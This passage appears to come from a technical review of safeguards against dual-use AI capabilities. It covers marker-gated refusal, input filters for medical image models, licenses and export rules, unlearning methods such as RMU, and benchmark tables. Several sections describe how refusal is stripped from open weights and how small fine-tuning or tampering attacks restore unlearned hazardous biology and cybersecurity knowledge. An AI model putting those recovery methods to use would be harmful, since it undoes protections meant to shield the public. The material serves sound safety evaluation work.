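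All these results describe models as their developers serve them. Users can remove refusal from an open-weight model with little loss of its other skills, as FitzGerald and colleagues found with one of their company's models.

### Keeping the knowledge behind a marker

Plain refusal training tends to spread from hazardous questions to harmless ones nearby. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose a method called Token Inoculation, which tries to make refusal more precise by teaching the model the hazardous answers as well. It works in three steps:

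1. The developer scores the sentences in a collection of biology texts for how hazardous they are and puts a special marker in front of the worst. The model then continues its training on these texts.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous questions in two versions. Without the marker, the correct response is a refusal. With the marker, it is the real answer.
3. In use, only the operator's server can write the marker. It doesn't do so for public users, and the model refuses.

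The main test is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge. Lee and colleagues compared accuracy on it with accuracy on parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, including its virology questions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest Qwen model they tested, the results were:

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
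|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Plain refusal training blocked the most hazardous answers, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 32 points. Token Inoculation lowered it by 5.5 points. The result varied with the model, and on Llama 3.1-8B, Token Inoculation lowered the score from 71.9% to 56.2%.

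Multiple-choice scores need some caution because requiring a single letter as the answer suppresses refusals that would appear in free text, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) shows with WMDP questions. Lee and colleagues therefore also asked the questions without answer options. Token Inoculation then refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and answered 5.3% correctly, compared with 42.7% for the original model. RMU almost never refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but 13.8% of its responses still contained details that at least one of three AI judges considered usable for harm, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation.

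The model still did worse on virology, the harmless neighboring subject. In free text, it refused 30.1% of the virology questions. That is better than the 48.2% for plain refusal training, but it is a serious defect in a tool for doctors. The model's share of correct virology answers fell from 34.3% to 29.5%.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether refusal becomes more selective when a model has more hazardous knowledge. They varied the share of hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This is a reason not to remove the knowledge, at least from hosted models. By analogy, a vision model that recognizes tanks well might be better at refusing to outline them, but no one seems to have tested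 this.

A user gains nothing by typing the marker, which raised the refusal rate on hazardous questions from 86.3% to 88.8% in the team's test. The protection depends on the model's weights staying with the operator, because anyone who downloaded them would have both the hazardous knowledge and the means to write the marker. Removable modules, a different form of access control, would let a developer release a model without the part that holds the skill.

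### Checking the picture before the model sees it

A filter in front of a polyp model would have to reject any input that isn't from a colonoscopy. This requires out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input resembles the model's training data.

How well detection works depends on how different the foreign pictures are. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes near cases from far ones. For a network that identifies instruments in gallbladder surgery, frames from bowel surgery with other instruments are near, while pictures of polyps or eye surgery are far. The paper tested 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets and found that the best methods for ordinary photographs were often not the best for medical images, so a hospital can't pick a detector from a general ranking.

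*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests a detector that estimates how probable an image is, given the training images, and rejects improbable ones. The detector made no errors on images far from the training data and had an average AUC of 0.90 on near ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of legitimate images would also accept about 29% of the near images. Rejecting the other 5% of legitimate images would be a nuisance in live colonoscopy video.

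A forest or an aerial view is presumably a far case for a polyp model, so a good detector should reject nearly all such images. This is an inference, because even the far images in these tests were medical. Gutbrod and colleagues deliberately left out everyday photographs and criticized an earlier benchmark for including them because, they said, such photographs have little relevance to medicine. But they are the most relevant images for a developer worried about misuse. The benchmarks also cover accidental differences, such as smoke in the picture or a different scanner. They don't measure how hard it would be for someone to alter a military image until it passed the check.

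Using a general vision-language model as the gatekeeper looks like a worse option. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 such models on small grids of medical images, asking whether one image didn't belong. The best model averaged 63.2% and a human expert 88.4%. Many models reported an odd one out in grids that had none, and Qwen3-VL-8B was right about only 2.9% of those grids. Telling an image of a forest from one of a bowel is much easier than most of these tasks, but a gatekeeper with so many false positives would also reject real patients' scans.

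Even an imperfect check is useful on a hosted service because the user can't switch it off, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Non-transferable learning is meant to solve this problem by training the network itself to perform badly outside its intended domain.

### Licenses, contracts and export rules

Legal terms can restrict a purpose directly, which neither a refusal nor an image check can do. Meta's 2025 license covers DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder that researchers have tested on many types of medical scan. Users may apply the model to medicine, but they agree not to use it for activities covered by US arms-export regulations or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, including those related to warfare and espionage. However, the license doesn't change the weights, and Meta has no technical means of seeing what people do with a downloaded copy. Developers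 can also use older models with looser terms. Meta released DINOv2 and SAM 2 under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict purpose, and *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* got its best camouflage scores with DINOv2 as the encoder.

Export rules carry heavier penalties than a license but tend to cover narrowly defined products. On January 6, 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a license to export certain geospatial software to any country except Canada. The rule covers software specially designed to train a deep convolutional network to analyze geospatial images and point clouds (three-dimensional scans). To fall under it, the software must do four things:

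- let a user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface
- standardize the examples' scale, color and rotation
- train the network to detect the object
- find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns

A polyp model does none of this, and a general encoder isn't specially designed for it, although someone could build a vehicle detector from either. US export regulations also generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to download, so a rule of this kind would do little to restrict open-weight models.

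A contract with a known customer can be more specific, as long as the customer accepts it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed over the terms for using Claude. The department wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported many other military uses but wrote that current AI systems weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in either excluded use but wouldn't let a supplier set the limits.

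The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's terms could keep Claude out of uses the company objected to, but they could not restrict what the department did with another supplier's model.

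## Unlearning and the damage to related skills

A developer who doesn't want to rely on refusals or on keeping the weights private can try to train the targeting skill out of the model. This is hard to do without damaging closely related skills. The clearest measurements of this damage come from language models, because researchers can test their hazardous and harmless knowledge with thousands of questions.

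### The training objective

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set. In the simplest version, training minimizes

*L*(*θ*) = −*F*(*θ*) + *α* *R*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *F* is the average loss on the forget set, *R* is the average loss on the retain set, and *α* sets how much the retain set counts. Each round of training has three steps:

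1. The program runs some forget examples through the model and works out which small change to each weight would make the predictions worse.
2. It runs some retain examples through the model and works out which changes would keep those predictions good.
3. It adds the two sets of changes together, with the second multiplied by *α*, and applies them.

Without the retain term, this is gradient ascent, which tends to ruin the whole model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the reversed training signal disrupts unrelated knowledge along with the target. This is partly because *F* has no upper limit, so training can keep making the model more wrong about the forget set long after the skill is gone. Developers limit the damage by adding the retain term, penalizing changes in the model's answers to retained material, or changing only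 the weights most closely tied to the target.

### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of dangerous knowledge for this research. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Questions about how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the experts asked about precursors and components instead, such as general methods for reconstructing viruses. Lee and colleagues later used the biology questions to test refusal.

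The team also introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It works on the model's internal representations rather than its answers:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses a fairly early layer.
2. The program draws a random direction *u* of length 1 and uses it throughout training.
3. On hazardous text, training pushes the layer's representation of each token (a word or part of a word) toward *c* *u*, where *c* is a fixed number.
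4. On harmless text, training holds the representation close to the one in the frozen copy.

If *h*(*t*) is the new representation of token *t* and *h*₀(*t*) is the original one, the two parts of the objective are

forget term = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* *u*‖² over hazardous text,

retain term = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over harmless text,

and training minimizes the forget term plus *α* times the retain term. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the forget term has a natural stopping point, because it reaches zero when every hazardous token lands on the target. For Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 and *α* to 1,200.

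An earlier version of RMU pushed representations in the direction from "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic to "You are a novice at" it. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction worked equally well, because the method worked by making the representations of hazardous text much larger than usual. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed mathematically that this kind of steering lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it produces. RMU may therefore disrupt the use of hazardous knowledge more than it deletes the knowledge. Li and colleagues also raise this possibility, since RMU changes only three layers.

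They removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from three models, with these results (in percent, where guessing gives 25):

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
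| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell close to the level of guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. But two of the three models lost virtually all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology, which medical students need. Scores in college biology, which is a little further from the unlearning target, fell by at most five points.

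Li and colleagues also removed whole school subjects from Zephyr-7B, which gives a rough idea of how far the damage spreads:

| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Score on a related subject |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 41.2 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 37.0 |

The collapse in jurisprudence is no surprise, because the subject overlaps heavily with law. In mathematics, the model lost more than half of its slight lead over the 25% expected from guessing, though Li and colleagues call the fall a small variation. In econometrics, it lost about a fifth of its lead. Unlearning can evidently damage two subjects by very different amounts even when they seem equally close to the removed one, so a developer has to measure the damage.

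### How the retain set can hide damage

Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers as a retain set, but they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the retained text was very different from the hazardous text, because text on similar subjects could restore the knowledge that had just been removed. With Wikitext, almost nothing in the training served to preserve the model's knowledge of virology. The team encouraged others to try the subject-specific sets.

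General tests also make the damage easy to miss. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if each counted equally, the loss of 26.5 points in virology would lower the average by less than half a point. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) measures the damage with "boundary" questions, which are harmless but very close to the hazardous ones. After RMU removed hazardous biology, accuracy fell by roughly 1% on MMLU's biology questions and 3% on its high-school and college questions, but by 51% on the boundary questions. ELM, a different method, showed a similar pattern when used to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B, with drops of 6%, 4% and 59%.

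Testers can also search for the failures. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) collects harmless prompts that the original models answered well and the unlearned ones didn't. One is a question about how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, which the unlearned model answered by repeating the word "here". Another, for a model treated with RMU, is about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. These examples were chosen to illustrate failure, so they don't show how common such failures are. But a retain set probably wouldn't include the mushroom question, even though a wrong answer could hurt someone.

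*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses Wikitext as the retain set. It presents a method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU and keeps MMLU scores slightly higher. The paper concentrates on MMLU topics close to the hazardous ones, which is better than using the overall average. But the school and college questions in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* were also close to the hazardous topics, and they did not reveal most of the damage.

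### ConceptGuard: the same concept in harmful and harmless use

The boundary questions test knowledge near the target. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) goes further and tests two uses of the same concept. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, including social engineering, encryption and surveillance. One text in each pair uses the concept harmfully, and the other uses it constructively. The harmful texts are GPT-3.5's answers to dangerous prompts, and GPT-5 wrote the harmless counterparts at similar length and detail.

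Each experiment has three stages. Kale and Harris first fine-tune a model on both halves of every pair. They then apply an unlearning method, with the harmful texts as the forget set and their partners as the retain set. Finally, another model scores the answers to new questions from 0 to 1, rating harmfulness on the harmful questions and usefulness on the harmless ones. The difference between these two averages is the contextual separation:

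separation = average helpfulness − average harmfulness.

They compared RMU with three other methods. The first was gradient ascent with a retain term. SimNPO directly penalizes the likelihood of harmful answers, while UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after turning down the harmful words. They also trained two comparison models on the harmless texts, one without the harmful prompts and one that learned to answer those prompts with refusals. On two of the models they tested, the scores were:

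| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: harm | Help | Separation | Qwen-2.5-3B: harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
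| Trained on harmless texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Gradient ascent removed the most harm and also the most benign ability: Llama lost 63% of its helpfulness and Qwen lost 85%. With UNDIAL, Llama lost 19% and Qwen lost 60%. RMU and SimNPO reduced helpfulness by only 8% to 14%, but they left about a third of the harmfulness in place. All four methods had the harmless half of every pair as retain data, so good pairs alone didn't prevent the damage.

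The model trained only on harmless texts did far better than any unlearned one. This shows that one set of weights can give useful answers with very little harm, at least in this setting. Its task was easier, though, because it never had to lose the harmful answers. Refusal training also beat every unlearning method on separation, but as Kale and Harris point out, the test doesn't measure whether the refusing model still has the capability.

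Unlearning may be more selective in larger models. RMU's separation between helpfulness and harmfulness rose from 0.26 in the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 0.53 in the one with 32 billion. In the largest model, RMU lowered harmfulness from 0.54 to 0.13 and helpfulness only from 0.71 to 0.66.

How well a concept was separated depended more on the concept than on the method. On the small Qwen model, surveillance and robotics were among the three worst-separated concepts under all four methods. On Llama, surveillance was in the bottom three under two of the four methods. These results are discouraging for removing a surveillance skill, but the evidence is weak because the test covers written answers about surveillance and the ranking changed from model to model.

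ConceptGuard probably makes unlearning look somewhat easier than it is. The models learned the harmful answers through fine-tuning just before unlearning, so a method could succeed by suppressing recently memorized text without changing anything learned in the original training. Kale and Harris also warn that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write in different styles, so a method might separate the two halves by style instead of purpose.

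### Protecting the harmless half of each pair

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses ConceptGuard's harmless requests to decide which parts of the model unlearning may change. The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Run the harmless requests through the model and record the vector *h* that enters a chosen layer at each token.
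2. Average the matrices *h* *h*ᵀ and find the leading directions of the result, taking enough of them to account for 95% of the total. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix *V*.
3. Build the projection *P* = *I* − *V* *V*ᵀ, which deletes everything along those directions.
4. Train a small addition to the layer's weights by gradient ascent on hazardous text, but pass its input through *P* first. The layer's weights change from *W* to *W* + *ΔW* *P*.

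If a vector *h* lies entirely along the protected directions, then *P* *h* = 0 and the layer's output doesn't change, whatever *ΔW* is. On average, 5% of the harmless signal falls outside the protected directions, and training can still alter that part's effect. To keep gradient ascent from diverging, Ronchetti replaces the loss *F* with 5 × tanh(*F*/5), which levels off at 5.

The method needs enough unprotected directions. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the directions for 100 harmless requests took up 8% of the available dimensions on average. That leaves plenty of room for changes, but it doesn't show that the hazardous skill lies in the remaining 92%.

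Ronchetti trained the additions on 800 passages about offensive cybersecurity and tested four small models on 519 new ConceptGuard pairs, the WMDP cybersecurity questions and MMLU:

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Hazardous questions correct | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
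| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Qwen's score on hazardous questions barely changed, so the knowledge was still there, even though the result resembled the selective removal a developer would want. The model answered far fewer hazardous requests and still answered every harmless one. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly makes a model more likely to give refusals it could already give. SmolLM3, which almost never refused before the training, didn't start refusing afterwards. The training text covered only cybersecurity, while the test requests covered all of ConceptGuard's subjects, which also suggests a general increase in refusal.

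Granite is the only model in the table that lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost twice as many points of general knowledge. With a second version of the method, which edits the weights directly without training, general scores also fell whenever hazardous scores fell substantially. Both results fit the prediction from the earlier worked example with shared and specific parts.

Ronchetti reports that benign performance stayed at 99.6% or higher in this version. This is the share of harmless requests that a model answered instead of refusing, whether or not the answers were right. Granite scored 99.8% even after losing 20 points on MMLU. Qwen's score didn't drop after unprotected training either, so the score isn't evidence that the projection preserved any skill. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU.

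### Whether harmless parts add up to a harmful skill

Barez and colleagues argue that better algorithms won't fully solve this problem, because capabilities differ from knowledge. A fact may have a fairly definite place in a model and in its training data, but a capability arises when the model combines many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless and useful elsewhere. A model that has lost every text about security exploits may still be able to construct an exploit from ordinary programming concepts. If it has lost one way to make a dangerous chemical, it might work out another from the chemistry it kept.

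If the developer leaves the underlying knowledge in place, the model can rebuild the skill, but removing that knowledge harms everyone who needs it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the extreme example of deleting all of high-school chemistry to prevent misuse, which would probably remove far too much. Barez and colleagues add that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may miss them in its own code. They consider unlearning much better suited to privacy, where the target is a specific record.

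The argument is strongest for models that reason well, because they can do more with the knowledge that remains after unlearning. But it is mostly conceptual, and Barez and colleagues don't measure how often models rebuild an unlearned skill.

One reply is that much of the observed damage came from badly chosen data. RMU used Wikipedia articles as its retain set, so the loss of virology knowledge doesn't prove that virology and bioweapons knowledge are inseparable. Matched pairs specify much more clearly what the model should keep. The ConceptGuard model trained only on harmless texts supports this reply by showing that the desired behavior is possible.

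Li and colleagues take a position between these two. They expect that a developer could remove the history of bioweapons programs from a model without much harm to medicine, because the material is mainly useful for attack. They are more cautious about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. They didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the damage. They suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists.

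The disagreement therefore depends on how much of a harmful skill is specific to that skill. Pairs can help a method find the specific part only if it exists. This again makes recognizing a type of tank a more promising skill to remove from image models than detecting concealed people.

### Applying this to an image model

Two of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU came from image classification. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set and shrinks them. Adapted to Zephyr-7B, both did more damage than RMU and removed less:

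| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 40.7% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 57.1% |

These scores are weak evidence of how well the two methods work on images. But Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB scored poorly because it works badly without most of the training examples that produced the unwanted knowledge, and this would matter for a polyp model too. A polyp model may never have trained on a picture of a soldier. Any ability to find soldiers would then come from features it learned for other purposes, so there would be no soldier pictures whose influence a developer could undo.

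RMU doesn't need the original examples, so it would be easier to adapt. A developer could collect pictures of concealed people and vehicles, push the encoder's representations of them toward *c* *u*, and hold its representations of colonoscopy frames in place. The damage to polyp detection might be small, because the two sets of pictures look so different. For the same reason, the encoder could satisfy both terms of the loss by learning to recognize outdoor scenes and scrambling its output only for them. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that RMU does something similar in language models, where much of its effect comes from noise added when hazardous text appears. In an encoder, this would be the kind of gate described earlier, and the shared features would remain intact.

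Adding closer pairs would make such a gate harder to learn. If the retain set also included camouflaged animals in forests, the encoder could no longer pass the test by reacting to trees. But it would have to keep the ability to find hidden objects outdoors and lose only the ability to tell a soldier from a deer. This might do little damage to medical skills, but someone could probably restore that ability with a small set of labeled pictures. If the animals are left out, training can target concealed-object detection itself, which also puts polyp detection at the greatest risk.

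The choice of medical test matters just as much. After unlearning, a model might still detect large polyps with clear outlines but lose features it needs to detect small, flat ones, much as unlearning preserved knowledge of college biology but not virology. A developer should therefore report scores separately for polyps with faint boundaries. Accuracy scores can also miss side effects, such as the visible flaws that appeared in generated pictures after a concept was suppressed.

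Ronchetti's results suggest a further problem with using the method for segmentation. It worked best on a model that already refused many hazardous requests and had almost no effect on SmolLM3. A polyp model has no existing refusals, so in this respect it is closer to SmolLM3.

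## Fine-tuning that brings unlearned skills back

If an unlearned model regains a skill after more training, the skill may have remained in the weights, or the new training data may have taught it again. The first case is more serious, because even harmless training might restore the skill. Researchers need carefully chosen controls to tell the two cases apart.

### Separating recovery from new learning

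The standard test comes from Deeb and Roger (2024). *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* first defines a fact as removed when the weights after unlearning no longer depend on it. For example, if unlearning removed the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948, the resulting weights would be the same, apart from random variation, had the real year been 1949. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero, where *θ* is the original weights, *U* is the unlearning method and *Y* is the answer.

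Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. They collect facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into a set *T* of 628 and a set *V* of 157.
2. They unlearn both sets.
3. They fine-tune the model on *T* alone.
4. They test it on *V*.

Since *T* doesn't contain the answers to *V*, a model that now does well on *V* must have kept those answers in its weights. The result is a recovery rate:

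recovery rate = accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after step 3 ÷ accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same training.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU (which scrambles internal representations) and training on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% under all three. That rate somewhat overstates the share of lost knowledge that came back, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about four-fifths of its lead over guessing. The forgotten years still came back even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on retained material down to 25%.

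The test works only if learning *T* doesn't help with *V*. To check this, Deeb and Roger made a list of invented people and birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of the list and trained it on one part. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, only slightly better than guessing.

They also taught a model the whole list by fine-tuning, then used unlearning to remove it. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Recently taught facts may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the original training. The harmful answers in ConceptGuard may also have been easier to remove, because the models had just learned them.

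Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test doesn't cover skills such as coding, which can't be split into independent facts. Detecting hidden soldiers has the same problem, because practice on some pictures would help any model with the others. For a skill, researchers need a second control, a model that never had it:

hidden skill = score of the unlearned model after fine-tuning − score of the never-trained model after the same fine-tuning.

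Henderson and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage by comparing against a model with random weights instead. Their measure also counts the help an attacker gets from features learned for legitimate tasks, so a model trained to detect polyps could give an attacker a head start even if it had no hidden targeting skill.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used the second control on arithmetic. They trained one language model on all four operations and a control on only addition and subtraction. They then trained the first model to imitate the control until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on multiplication and division for 500 steps (a step is one update of the weights), the first model picked up the skills much faster than the control. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same control, learned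 them at about the control's speed. The first model must therefore have kept something useful for multiplication that didn't show in its outputs.

This also suggests a remedy, which is to unlearn the skill and then train a fresh network to imitate the result. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that adding noise to the old weights, rather than replacing them completely, could match the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

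### Hazardous knowledge comes back quickly

In 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a little fine-tuning can bring back unlearned skills. They used Zephyr-7B, which scored 64.4% on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP before unlearning. They compared RMU with NPO, which lowers the probability of hazardous answers, and with DPO, which trained the model to prefer refusals.

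| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 10 harmless examples | After 5 hazardous examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered completely. Ten harmless texts could hardly have taught a model the hazardous biology it regained, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. The examples came from the retain set, which covers material such as general biology, although Łucki and colleagues call them unrelated. RMU's developers had already noticed that training on text about related subjects could restore what they had removed. In this test, RMU was less durable than ordinary refusal training.

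*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on Llama 3 8B, limiting every fine-tuning run to 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows hazardous biology scores and a fluency score out of 1 for five of the methods. The tampering column gives the best result from any change to the model's weights or internal activity.

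| Version | Unlearned | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

TAR, which trains a model to withstand tampering, was the only method that mostly prevented fine-tuning from restoring hazardous knowledge, but it left the model barely able to write. The gradient ascent model was just as damaged, yet fine-tuning still restored its hazardous knowledge, so severe damage to a model doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

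Che and colleagues had no control model that lacked the knowledge, and some of their fine-tuning used hazardous text, so new learning may explain part of the recovery. But new learning can't easily explain the fastest cases, in which a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points.

They recommend tampering as a test even for hosted models, whose users can't change the weights. Testers can't try every prompt, but fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might extract. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 model versions, and at least as well as undisclosed attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65.

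Unlearning can look durable when it is tested only against weak attacks. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some well-known unlearning methods slowed the recovery of unlearned skills, but only when the attacker changed the weights very gradually. None prevented recovery across a wide enough range of settings. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives the attacker the same 50 documents for every model. This makes the comparison fair but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't establish how strong an attack any of the models could withstand.

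### The best result so far

The most durable unlearning on Deeb and Roger's test seems to be that of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They combined three techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. CIR removes the most common directions from each update, so that unlearning changes less of what other skills use. Their own addition, MCU, also ignores the most common directions when it measures how much the model has forgotten. Their results for hazardous biology on Llama 3.1 8B were:

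| Version | Unlearned | After fine-tuning on other removed facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

After fine-tuning, the full combination still scored close to guessing, and it lost almost no general knowledge. Its cybersecurity score rose from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. This is much better than any result from 2024, and it shows that fine-tuning doesn't always restore unlearned facts easily. But severe damage to neighboring subjects may not show up in MMLU scores, as happened with RMU and virology. The test also covers separate facts rather than a skill.

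### Recovery through harmless fine-tuning

Users could restore a removed skill by accident. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of training on Wikipedia text returned models treated with earlier unlearning methods to their original scores on hazardous biology. The paper's own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to training on Wikipedia text but failed when the models were trained on harmless biology papers.

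Fine-tuning is more likely to bring back removed text when the new text is similar to it, though sharing a subject may not matter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel and brought parts of it back by training on descriptions of the characters. The paper attributes this kind of recovery mainly to similar sentence structure. Training on harmless sentences built like the forgotten ones changes the weights in much the same way as training on the forgotten sentences would.

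Fine-tuning on harmless data usually restores less of an unlearned skill than fine-tuning on the removed material itself. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some models seemed robust when fine-tuned only on retained data, but recovered most of the forgotten content when the data also included forgotten examples. A developer who tests only with harmless data could therefore reassure a hospital about accidental recovery, but would learn little about what a determined attacker could recover.

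### Erased classes and images

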